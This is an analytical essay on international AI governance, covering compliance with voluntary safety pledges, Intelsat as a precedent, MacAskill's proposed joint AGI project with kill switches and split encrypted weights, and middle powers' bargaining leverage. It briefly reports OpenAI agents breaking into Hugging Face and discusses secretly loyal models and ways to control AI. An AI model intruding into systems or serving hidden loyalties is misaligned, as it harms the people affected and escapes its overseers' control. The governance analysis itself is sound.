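BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta did not sign. xAI is also missing from the list. Google and Meta had agreed to the American framework three months earlier, which could suggest that they prefer a US-led arrangement. That seems plausible for Meta, which had also refused the European code while accepting the White House commitments. Google's case is less clear, because it had signed the European code and Hassabis had called for close cooperation with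 other democracies. Perhaps Google disliked something in the text, or didn't want to endorse a declaration that the US government hadn't signed.

The table shows a mixed pattern among the six large US developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft sign both American and foreign arrangements, Google signs most of them, Meta tends to favour American ones, and xAI is selective. A US-led arrangement would probably get all six more easily than a French-led one. That is useful for someone designing a programme, but it falls well short of showing that the firms must join a US-led arrangement before they would join any other.

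### Signing and complying

A pledge can attract many signatures because it requires very little. The first White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any on the market, so they excluded GPT-4 and every other product the companies were already selling. The September 2023 version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best, so it also placed some obligations on weaker developers, whose new models might not surpass the best on the market.

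Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that each of the 16 signatories had done what it promised. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

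These scores probably understate compliance. A company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret, and some signatories hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the six highest scores, and earlier signatories tended to do better. But the leading laboratories might have done much of this work without any pledge, and Wang and colleagues can't tell how much difference the commitments made. The White House had not set up any way to monitor the commitments.

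Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to check, because each company had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI did so in time, but Wildeford noted in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that Mistral, the host country's leading AI company, had not. By then, the number of signatories had grown to 20. All three Chinese signatories and five of the other 17 had still published no framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Chinese firms can therefore join an arrangement well before it has any effect on them.

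Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee much either. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 published ones against 65 criteria, many of them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%, three times the median, which puts the median at about 18%. They also found many of the promises too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. (This doesn't mean that firms take Seoul less seriously than the White House, since 18% measures the quality of a document and 53% measures evidence of conduct.)

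The strongest promise companies made at Seoul was to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. Each company sets its own threshold and decides when a model has crossed it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several outside experts told Fortune that the incident may have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's policy, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but it deactivated the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it. That may have been the right response, but outsiders can't check whether it fulfilled OpenAI's pledge.

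The Paris Call has the same weakness. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor penalties in the French presidency's announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic could sign it in November without changing their release plans, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would accept a French-led limit on training. Their agreement to the US framework three months earlier is somewhat more informative, because the government had just shown what it could do to a company that refused.

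## How would an international project be built around a dominant United States?

The most detailed plan for a joint AI project would give the United States just over half of the votes. The United States could settle ordinary questions alone but would have to persuade its allies before any major decision. The plan copies Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and 14 other countries set up in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. US firms would have to stop training frontier models outside the project, which goes far beyond the pledges they have signed so far.

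### How Intelsat began

In 1961 the United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. Two days after the Soviet Union put the first man into space, President Kennedy asked aides how the country could still win, and one of their answers was a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, gives two further motives for the network. The US government wanted to reach developing countries before communism did, and to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly. Most of AT&T's overseas traffic was with Europe, so the company had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries.

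Congress created a company called Comsat in 1962 to build the network with other nations. Telephone and telegraph carriers held half of its shares and the general public the other half. The government had committed itself to an international system without consulting any foreign partner and with only a vague idea of how the system would work.

The US government was much clearer about its bargaining position. The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), written for talks in Rome that February, said that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the early years, while the United States had a monopoly on the rockets and the technology. It said the Europeans would probably demand promises about the long-term structure in return for letting Comsat manage the system in the meantime. The delegates were also to make clear that Soviet reluctance would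 not delay the project.

Washington kept the United Nations and the developing countries out of the negotiations because it expected them to want one vote per country and feared that the Soviet Union would use the UN to cause delay. It insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia to counterbalance the Europeans, who bargained as a bloc.

Fifteen countries signed an interim agreement on 20 August 1964, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010), only six months after the Rome talks. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists voting shares for 19 prospective members, including 61% for the United States, 8.4% for Britain, 6.1% each for France and West Germany, and 0.05% for the Vatican. These shares reflected estimates of international telephone traffic, but the estimates also counted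 very long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share.

A simple majority settled most questions, so the United States could win them alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, needed the American votes plus 12.5 points from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 points between them, so at least one European country had to agree. But if the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, some of these decisions needed only 8.5 points from other members, which those three countries could supply. Europe could therefore delay a budget or a launch but could not block it for good. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

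### How the American share fell

Any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, could join Intelsat later, on financial terms that the existing members set. Yemen, Pakistan, Nigeria and Venezuela all acceded in 1965. Everyone's share shrank to make room for newcomers, but the newcomers' original shares could never add up to more than 17%. The US share could therefore fall no lower than 83% of 61%, which is 50.6%. (Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1%, but this must be a slip, because the US share could then have dropped to 49.9% and cost the country its majority.)

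In return for these terms, the United States had promised to renegotiate. Intelsat's governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the US government had to call a conference within three months of receiving its report. The talks opened on time, but the new treaty took effect only in February 1973, three years later than planned. It capped the American share at 40%, phased out Comsat's role as manager and added an assembly in which each country had one vote. By 1996 the US share was 19%, still the largest among 139 members, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by the GAO, the congressional audit office.

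The United States could have stalled, since the interim terms stayed in force until a new treaty replaced them. It did not, which is the best evidence in Intelsat's history that a dominant founder can give up formal control on schedule. But the United States already had what it wanted most, a global network, and had expected its technological lead to shrink anyway.

The United States also had power that didn't depend on votes. A US government memo in the National Archives, with a November 1968 telegram attached, records the position that the United States should refuse to launch any country's communications satellite unless the satellite's use fitted Intelsat's objectives. No other country could yet set up a regional network without American rockets, so this amounted to a veto over competitors.

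American support for Intelsat didn't last. From the mid-1980s the US government encouraged private companies to compete with the organisation it had founded. A 1999 bill would have barred Intelsat from selling directly to American customers until it privatised, and would have required the United States to withdraw if Intelsat had not privatised properly by 2002. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999) explains the approach by describing Intelsat as an organisation that the United States "can influence, but not control".

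Congress passed a law along these lines in 2000, and Intelsat became a private company in July 2001. Congress was only part of the cause, since the GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004) reports that Intelsat's own decision-makers had come to see intergovernmental decision-making as too slow for a competitive market. Many developing countries objected because they worried about losing affordable service, but they did not prevent the change. The United States had less than a fifth of the votes by then, but it had the most lucrative telecommunications market in the world.

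### Where the comparison with AI fails

MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat remains a useful model despite several differences between satellites and AGI. They put the AI market at over $600 billion and the satellite communications market at about $23 billion. This could make a deal easier, because even a small share of the AI market would be worth a lot. But AGI would also have far more military uses, and the US government may not want to share a system that can plan wars or find weaknesses in its own networks.

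Private ownership is a more serious obstacle. The US government had a monopoly on American rockets in the 1960s, so AT&T could not have put a network into orbit without its help. Today's frontier laboratories don't depend on the government in this way. Comsat also started from nothing, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have models, customers and shareholders, and would all want something in return for joining.

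The United States also depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, because the Netherlands and Taiwan play roles in the chip supply chain that nobody else can currently fill. MacAskill and Hadshar expect this to get the allies better terms but slow the negotiations. The Intelsat talks went quickly partly because Europe had no good alternative. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, then realised they lacked the technology.

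Intelsat had almost no competition for over a decade, which an AI project could not count on. The Soviet Union did not launch a rival, Intersputnik, until 1971, and it stayed tiny. The best Chinese AI developers are months behind the American ones. If a joint project took two years to set up, as Intelsat did, it would probably face several capable rivals from the start.

Timing may be the worst problem. Europe accepted an American majority in 1964 because it expected to bargain from a stronger position later, and the committee's decisions about satellites in 1965 were unlikely to prevent that. With AGI, the first few years could settle nearly everything. The draft treaty attached to MacAskill's own proposal could delay the permanent arrangements until five years after AGI is developed, or until 2045 if that comes sooner. By then, a country that controls AGI might have little need to bargain.

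### MacAskill's design

MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, published the proposal in January 2026 under the working name "Intelsat for AGI". He made it specific so that others could criticise it, and he expects many of the details to be wrong.

The project would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because of their roles in making chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member. Other governments and very large companies could also buy in.

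The project would divide its equity as follows.

| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Non-founding members, who buy in stages | 23% | Countries only |

A country is in good standing if it doesn't train very large models without permission and doesn't attack the members. Countries in good standing share the 10%, with half divided equally and half divided by population. A country could therefore earn a small share of the profits just by meeting these conditions. It is less clear whether it would also get a vote, because MacAskill ties votes to equity but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

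The founders would invest in proportion to their equity. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that much, the US would pay $520 billion and the other eight founders an average of $19 billion each, a large sum for a small economy such as New Zealand's. By comparison, Intelsat's founders budgeted $200 million for their whole system.

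The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI closer, but MacAskill thinks that is worth accepting for the sake of safety, because a project far ahead of everyone else could stop for a few months at a dangerous point. The argument works only if the members stop when they should, and a project that had spent a trillion dollars to get ahead would face strong pressure to use its lead instead of pausing.

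### Who wins a vote

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States would win them alone with 52%. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. They include:

- which company develops the AGI
- limits on the values and loyalties the developers give it
- when to deploy a model or release its weights
- whether a country is in good standing
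- changes to the treaty

A major decision would need two thirds of the nine founders, which is six, so the United States would need the support of five of the other eight. Any four of those eight could block it. The others could not pass anything without the United States, because they would have at most 48% of the votes.

The two-thirds vote can be harder to reach than the required number of founders. Suppose that countries buy the whole 23% and that every share counts. The United States and all eight other founders would together have 67%, just above the two thirds required. If the eight had equal shares, the United States and five of them would have only 61.4%, about five points short. The United States would then have to win over more founders or some of the newer members, and those members would have real bargaining power.

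If companies buy the 23% instead, their equity might not count towards the vote total, because companies get profits but no votes. The United States would then have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to pass the two-thirds test alone. The founders' rule would be the only remaining check on it.

| What counts towards the total | Total votes | US share |
|---|---|---|
| All equity | 100 | 52% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% |
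| All except the 23% for sale and the 10% for countries in good standing | 67 | 77.6% |

This could happen even if companies never bought a share. The project would sell the 23% in stages, and if unsold equity carries no vote, the United States would start with the same 67.5%. Its share of the vote would fall below two thirds once other countries had bought more than one percentage point, or more than 11 points if the 10% did not count.

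The main proposal includes the founders' rule, but MacAskill's draft treaty leaves it out, presumably by oversight. Under the treaty text, a major decision needs only two thirds of the vote share. If governments signed that text and left company shares out of the total, the United States could choose the developer, deploy the model and amend the treaty without anyone else's consent.

The treaty could fix this in simple ways. It could include the founders' rule and count company equity in the total as if the companies had abstained. It could also copy Intelsat and require a fixed number of points beyond those of the largest member, so the United States would always need someone else's support, however large its share became.

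The list of major decisions also omits when to start training a model, though it covers when to deploy one. The members would agree by a two-thirds vote on a policy for managing risks as models improve, and that policy could limit training. Anything the policy left open, such as whether to begin a larger training run this month or next year, would presumably be an ordinary decision that the United States could make alone. The omission is serious if the main danger comes from building the system.

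### Data centres and divided weights

Votes matter little if the country with the data centres can ignore them, so MacAskill would put only half of the project's computing power in the United States and spread the rest among the other founders. Every data centre would have a kill switch accessible to the leaders of all nine countries. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder one part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six of the nine agreed.

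These measures are meant to stop the United States from building AGI with its allies' money and then taking it over. The divided weights look like better protection than the kill switch. A government that seized a data centre could hold it while its engineers looked for the switch, but it could not order Japan or Germany to hand over a key. However, the weights have to be decrypted somewhere for the model to run, so this protection is weakest while the model is in use.

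The division of the weights also gives the other founders more power than their votes do. Decrypting the model takes six founders, and there are eight others, so they could do it without the United States. Deploying it would then break the rules, because deployment needs two thirds of the votes and they hold fewer, but American officials might reasonably worry that they would deploy it anyway.

It is also unclear whether one country could use the kill switch alone. If so, a small country such as New Zealand could shut down the world's most important computers during a trade dispute. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a better version, in which each country would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would keep running as long as enough messages arrived. The members could set the required number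 of messages so that any two thirds of the countries could stop the data centres but no single country could.

### Buying shares instead

Bostrom's own proposal is called open global investment. One or more companies would develop AGI, probably in the United States, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom considers the present situation a rough version of this arrangement, which doesn't need a new international organisation.

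One attraction of the model is that it relies on existing company law and property rights and needs no treaty or large public budget. The firms would probably prefer it too, since they would keep running their own projects rather than become contractors. Foreign investors would profit if an American company succeeded, which might make their governments a little less desperate to beat it.

Bostrom also argues that it would be fairer than a national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. It is about 0.89 for the world's wealth, and Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership. If every American had an equal stake in a US government project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's population.

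These numbers do show that a national project is less democratic than it sounds, but they are only rough evidence. The figure for stock ownership is a guess, based on how much more unequal American shareholdings are than American wealth. It also covers stocks in general, whereas founders, employees and early investors own much of the AI laboratories. National projects and private companies also exclude different people. A nurse in Ohio with no savings would have a stake only in the national project, and a billionaire in Mumbai only in the companies.

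A bigger problem is that a share of the profits need not bring any control. Bostrom's example includes three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Everyone in the world could buy the one-vote shares, but the 1,000-vote shares might go to founders and other key parties. Bostrom would like both votes and profits to be spread widely, and points out that small groups already hold the controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta.

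Anthropic separates ownership from control in a different way. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board. A foreign government could therefore buy a large stake without being able to choose most of the directors.

There may be good reasons for this structure, which makes it harder for ordinary shareholders to press Anthropic to put profit before safety. But the foreign shareholders whom Bostrom wants to bring in would also get a share of the profits without being able to control the board. The model would therefore do more to share the benefits of AI with them than to let them govern it.

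The US government could also limit foreign influence over companies that sell voting shares, because a federal committee reviews foreign investments and can block a stake or restrict its voting rights. Owning shares also gives investors no special right to use a company's product. A French pension fund with Anthropic shares would have lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026, like every other foreign customer.

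Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several. If there were several, shared ownership alone would do little to slow them down, since each would still want to beat the others. The model could accommodate a limit on pace, but governments would have to add it.

### A single exclusive consortium

Other authors think the main danger is that anyone builds such systems in a hurry, which spreading ownership doesn't address. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that one institution do all the world's advanced AI research. Its members would ban everyone else from training models with more than a certain amount of compute. Cloud companies would enforce the ban at first, since they already track how much compute their customers use, and the members would later monitor the chips themselves.

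MAGIC would use its monopoly differently from MacAskill's project, which would build larger models sooner to gain room to pause. MAGIC would start with models no more capable than those of 2023 and try to make them provably safe. It would move on only if it succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. It would also be located in a neutral place, whereas MacAskill would put half of the computing power in the United States.

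MAGIC could begin much like a US-led arrangement. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and a few other countries that oversee most frontier development could each impose a national ban, and that these bans could form the basis for a treaty. Membership would be open to every country, and all members would share the benefits, but only carefully vetted researchers would see the most sensitive work.

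The proposal sets aside whether any of this is politically feasible. It also depends on compute remaining a good measure of what a model can do. As algorithms improve, the members would have to keep lowering the limit, and the ban would affect more and more ordinary companies and universities. The starting point is also out of date, because anyone can now download models much stronger than the best of 2023. A ban could limit further progress but not take the world back to that level.

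### The case against one Western project

MacAskill's project and MAGIC both assume that a monopoly would be safer than competition. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, questions this. Their best guess is that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good, although they stress how uncertain they are.

The main worry about a single project is that it would concentrate power. When several companies compete, each has a reason to sell its best models widely and the expertise to notice if a rival does something sinister. A single project would have less reason to sell its models and would work more closely with the US government. Someone inside it could also more easily build a model secretly loyal to one person. A small group might then be able to seize power permanently.

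Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that a merger would bring the expected benefits. It would reduce racing among Western companies, but regulation could also reduce it somewhat, and competition sometimes encourages companies to look safer than their rivals. China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up. A single project would be easier to defend against theft but would also attract more determined thieves.

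MacAskill's project would be international, so eight other governments would watch over it, which helps with part of the problem. A president who wanted to misuse the system would have to get round the founders' rule, the kill switches and the divided weights. But international oversight would not bring back the competing companies, and Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it. Technical locks are a better answer than promises, though nobody has yet tested them against a government determined to get past them.

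The case for a monopoly depends on how large the dangers are. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is 50% could accept their analysis of power and still want a single project if it made a long pause possible. MacAskill supports an international project only tentatively, and names the concentration of power as one of the main reasons for hesitation.

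Hadshar and Davidson do not think a merger of AI projects is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, the market can support at least two developers. A government can also oversee private companies closely without merging them, as it does with defence contractors. They suggest a compromise in which a central project would train and test the basic model, then share something close to its best version with many companies, which would adapt and sell it.

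### Starting with a few countries

If governments want a joint project, Intelsat's history suggests they should start with a small group. The first agreement took two years from the act of Congress that led to it. The permanent one, which involved many more countries, took four years from the first conference to its entry into force. Even two years is a long time in AI, but a negotiation among a hundred governments would almost certainly take longer. The United States would also be unlikely to get a majority of the votes in such a negotiation, and without one it might not join.

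Nine countries with about a tenth of the world's people would write the rules for everyone. MacAskill admits that this is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks the realistic alternative is a single country making all the decisions. India, which has nearly a fifth of the world's people, would receive a free share of about 0.9% of the equity, half of what the average founder other than the United States would have.

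Countries that joined later could buy more equity but could not become founders. If India or France bought 10% of the equity, it would have more votes than any founder except the United States, yet it would still not count towards the six founders needed for a major decision. Intelsat also limited newcomers' votes, but it had a date for renegotiation and no permanent class of founders with a separate veto. A better AI treaty would let large later investors become founders and schedule a renegotiation before AGI, while other countries still had bargaining power.

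The United States could also leave. Under the interim Intelsat agreement, a country could withdraw on three months' notice if it paid what it owed, including its share of future costs under existing contracts. MacAskill's draft treaty sets no terms for withdrawal. If the United States left, it would keep half the data centres and probably most of the engineers and companies that had done the work. The other founders would have the remaining data centres and enough keys to decrypt the model, so they would keep a working copy. That might give the United States a stronger reason to stay than any penalty in the treaty, but only until American companies had trained a better model on their own.

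## What bargaining power and alternatives do other countries have?

Several countries supply machines, chips or materials that US AI firms can't do without, but nearly all of them would lose more than the United States if they cut off supply. Acting alone, each could probably win somewhat better terms from the US government. They would have more bargaining power as a group, especially if they negotiated before US firms developed AGI.

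### Dutch lithography machines

Middle powers are countries other than the United States and China with enough wealth, talent or industry to affect AI development. Of these, the Netherlands seems to have the best source of bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the world's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits on the most advanced chips. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) points out that in an extreme dispute with Washington, Europe could delay new machines or refuse to maintain the ones TSMC already has in Taiwan. Refusing maintenance would probably hurt sooner, because TSMC could keep making chips without new machines.

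In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former US and Dutch officials about an earlier dispute to test how much bargaining power the monopoly gives the Netherlands. From 2022 to 2024, the United States pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML selling China its most capable deep-ultraviolet machines, an older type than EUV. The Dutch agreed in January 2023 and imposed controls that June, but they let ASML keep shipping for months afterwards. China's share of the company's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

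This was less of a Dutch success than it looks. Dylan found that the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and that the Dutch revoked the extra licences soon after Washington learned of them. No former US official said that fear of Dutch retaliation had restrained the United States. It held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances.

ASML can't easily defy the United States because it depends on American technology. The light source for its EUV machines comes from a subsidiary in San Diego, and ASML makes the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Dylan concludes that a monopoly gives a middle power real leverage only if the leading power can't replace the product, would lose more from a cut-off than the middle power, and can't win by escalating. Nobody can replace ASML's machines, but the Netherlands would probably lose more from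 a cut-off than the United States and couldn't withstand American retaliation for long.

The interviews may understate what the Dutch would do in an emergency. The dispute was about sales to China, which were hardly worth a break with the US. A government that feared for its sovereignty might accept much greater losses.

### Chips, memory and materials

TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced processors, according to Negele and colleagues, so Taiwan could halt most of the growth in American computing power within months. But Taiwan's government is among the least likely to do so, because it relies on American weapons, and perhaps American forces, to deter China. It is also very unlikely to sell its best chips to China, which claims its territory. TSMC's factories in Arizona will weaken Taiwan's leverage over time.

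South Korean companies lead in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip. The American firm Micron also makes it, but could not quickly replace its Korean competitors. If South Korea withheld this memory, it would risk its security as well as its sales, since it relies on US troops to deter North Korea.

Japanese firms make most of the advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers need for lithography. In 2019 Japan put pressure on South Korea during a political dispute by tightening controls on exports of three chipmaking materials. Korean firms found other suppliers and kept their factories running, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. US firms and their suppliers would presumably do the same, though they would struggle if several countries cut them off at once.

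A developer that could reach AGI with the chips it already had could ignore all of these threats.

### Markets and the EU's AI Act

US firms need foreign customers to pay for ever larger training runs, and the EU has about 440 million consumers and 17% of the world's economy. The EU has used access to its market as leverage before. For example, it required Switzerland to accept free movement of people in return for partial access. Negele and colleagues suggest that the EU could similarly demand guarantees about access to frontier models.

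But if the EU shut out US models, European companies would lose access to them, which is what they fear Washington will cause. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* cites an EU estimate that the bloc depends on foreign providers for more than 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. Most European businesses still care more about performance than about where their software comes from. The EU could more easily carry out a threat against other American exports.

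The AI Act gives the EU a more direct power over US firms. Its rules on general-purpose models apply to any firm that offers one in the EU, wherever the firm trained it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order the developer to reduce risks, and restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a firm with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

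Firms often follow EU rules everywhere because one version of a model is cheaper to maintain than two. Negele and colleagues warn that firms are more likely to offer different features in different regions if the rules seem unstable. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. A firm could therefore build a very dangerous system in California and use it only for its own research, and the Commission would have little power over it. The Commission can keep a model out of Europe, but it can't make a US firm supply one.

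### Energy, money and researchers

Electricity could become the main limit on AI by 2030, which would help countries with plenty of it, according to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026). Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers more leverage than any other input. It points to the Gulf states' cheap fuel and to the cool climates of Sweden, Canada and Finland, where data centres need less energy.

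The United Arab Emirates has already made a deal of this kind. Negele and colleagues report that it could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for a huge campus in Abu Dhabi. In return, it promised to invest in US data centres of comparable scale and to align its security standards with American ones.

A country with a good site for data centres still has to compete with many others. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists plans for almost 24 gigawatts of large data centres in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, and forecasts about 370 gigawatts worldwide by 2031. Losing any one of these countries would inconvenience US firms, but they could build elsewhere. The EU is poorly placed to compete because its industrial electricity cost 158% more than America's in 2023 and data centres there take about four years to get permits.

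Rich countries could also invest in leading AI companies once they go public, in return for guaranteed access to models, as Forethought suggests in its newsletter. Such a guarantee would not have helped in June 2026, because Anthropic had to obey the Commerce Department regardless of its contracts.

Researchers give other countries less bargaining power than it might seem. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties to countries other than the United States and China. But this includes anyone who comes from such a country, even if they have worked in California for twenty years. Where researchers work matters more, and Negele and colleagues report that most top researchers were in US organisations in 2022, with about 8% in continental Europe and 8% in the UK. Governments might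 attract some home with good salaries and enough chips. Democracies would find it much harder to order them home, and many would apply for American citizenship instead.

### MacAskill's threats and offers

MacAskill's proposal for Forethought lists what other countries could threaten if the United States tried to build AGI alone, and what they could offer if it agreed to a joint project. The table adds a rough judgement of how seriously the US government would take each threat or offer.

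| Threat or offer | Is it credible? |
|---|---|
| Withhold chips or chipmaking machines | Somewhat, if the main suppliers act together |
| Sell them to China instead | Barely, since most suppliers fear China more |
| Ban citizens from working on US projects | No |
| Close markets to US AI | Partly, but it would hurt domestic firms |
| Start a rival AGI project | Partly, but it would take years |
| Attack data centres or go to war | Only in an extreme emergency |
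| Share the cost | Yes |
| Give the project first claim on chips and expand production | Yes |
| Encourage researchers to join | Yes, though many already work in the US |

The offers are more credible than the threats because both sides would gain from them. The best offer may be to expand chip production. Europe 2031 predicts that growth in the world's computing power will slow, mainly because of a shortage of EUV machines, of which ASML makes only about 70 a year. A government that helped ASML expand would offer something that US money alone can't buy quickly. However, ASML and TSMC already want to sell more, so Washington might get much of the extra production without giving anything in return.

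MacAskill concedes that many of the threats are very unlikely today. He thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed AGI was close, because a country facing the loss of all its power might do things it would never consider now. He also argues that the threats need not be very credible, since the United States would still control most decisions in his proposed project.

That may be true of small concessions, but the project requires large ones. An American president would have to let other countries block the release of a model and give their leaders access to kill switches in US data centres. The US government might also become less willing to share control if it believed AGI was close.

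### Joining on US terms

The easiest strategy for a middle power is to accept American leadership and make itself useful. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In an interview that Reed summarises, Leicht recommends that the United States build the models and its allies supply parts, manufacturing and data centres in exchange for access to the models.

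There is a decent economic case that other countries have bargaining power. Companies need factories, workers, expertise and customers to make money from AI, and most of these are outside the United States. Forethought suggests that if competition keeps AI cheap, a good part of the gains could go to countries that never train a frontier model.

The strategy fails if Washington cuts off access, as it did in June 2026. Anthropic had just given institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, access to its Mythos model for cyber defence (Fortune, 2026). The institutions lost access less than two weeks later, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026). This happened to Japan and South Korea despite their being US allies with important positions in the chip supply chain.

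European politicians were alarmed. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*, a Romanian account of Euronews reporting, quotes the British MP Al Carns as saying that British companies had been testing the model and hospitals had been piloting it when a foreign government turned it off. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation that depends on others for its technology can be disconnected overnight. The Dutch politician Geert Wilders wrote that he wanted Claude Fable 5 back. He proposed developing Dutch models faster, and apparently didn't suggest using ASML to put pressure on Washington.

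Canada's reaction shows why countries stay close to the United States anyway. On 14 June, Prime Minister Mark Carney warned that the restrictions showed the danger of relying too heavily on American providers (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Three days later, at the G7 lunch, he accepted that the United States could lead (The Next Web). Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the other foreign leaders didn't dispute American leadership either (Quartz, 2026), though OpenAI had an interest in saying so.

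Carney's two positions are compatible, because a country that can't soon replace American models has good reason to want a seat in any forum where Washington decides who gets them. Canada has also kept other options open. In October its AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for like-minded countries to form coalitions that would build AI as well as govern it, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

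### Bargaining as a bloc

MacAskill wants democracies to form a coalition before any deal with Washington, and such a coalition would help with the weaknesses Dylan found in the Dutch case. The United States could punish the Netherlands alone with fairly little harm to itself, but punishing the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea together would endanger its own supply of chips. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) similarly argues that no middle power alone can match the United States or China, but that together they can preserve some independence.

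A bloc would also need an alternative if the United States refused its terms. Forethought's newsletter argues that the only real one is China, and that middle powers should be willing to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment if the United States denies them frontier AI, though it describes this as well outside acceptable politics at present. This would be a strange threat for Japan or Taiwan to make, and European countries that made it could lose American military protection. Middle powers could instead build their own models, which would be less alarming but take longer.

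Keeping the bloc together may be harder than forming it. The US can offer separate deals to the bloc's members, as it did to the Emirates. The EU may not act as one either, because its members control most export licences and some decisions need unanimity. Hungary alone once held up an €18 billion aid package for Ukraine.

By October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had issued a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models. Norway and Finland led it, and the signatories included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the Emirates. Britain did not sign, even though its AI Security Institute is among the strongest government testing bodies. Chatham House describes the statement as only a call to action. It would be stronger if the signatories had agreed how to respond together the next time Washington cuts one of them off.

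### Building together

In a blueprint published by Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues make the fullest case for an alternative to American models. The group of 29 researchers and policy experts, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, argue that without such an alternative, countries outside the United States and China must choose between depending on foreign AI and falling behind.

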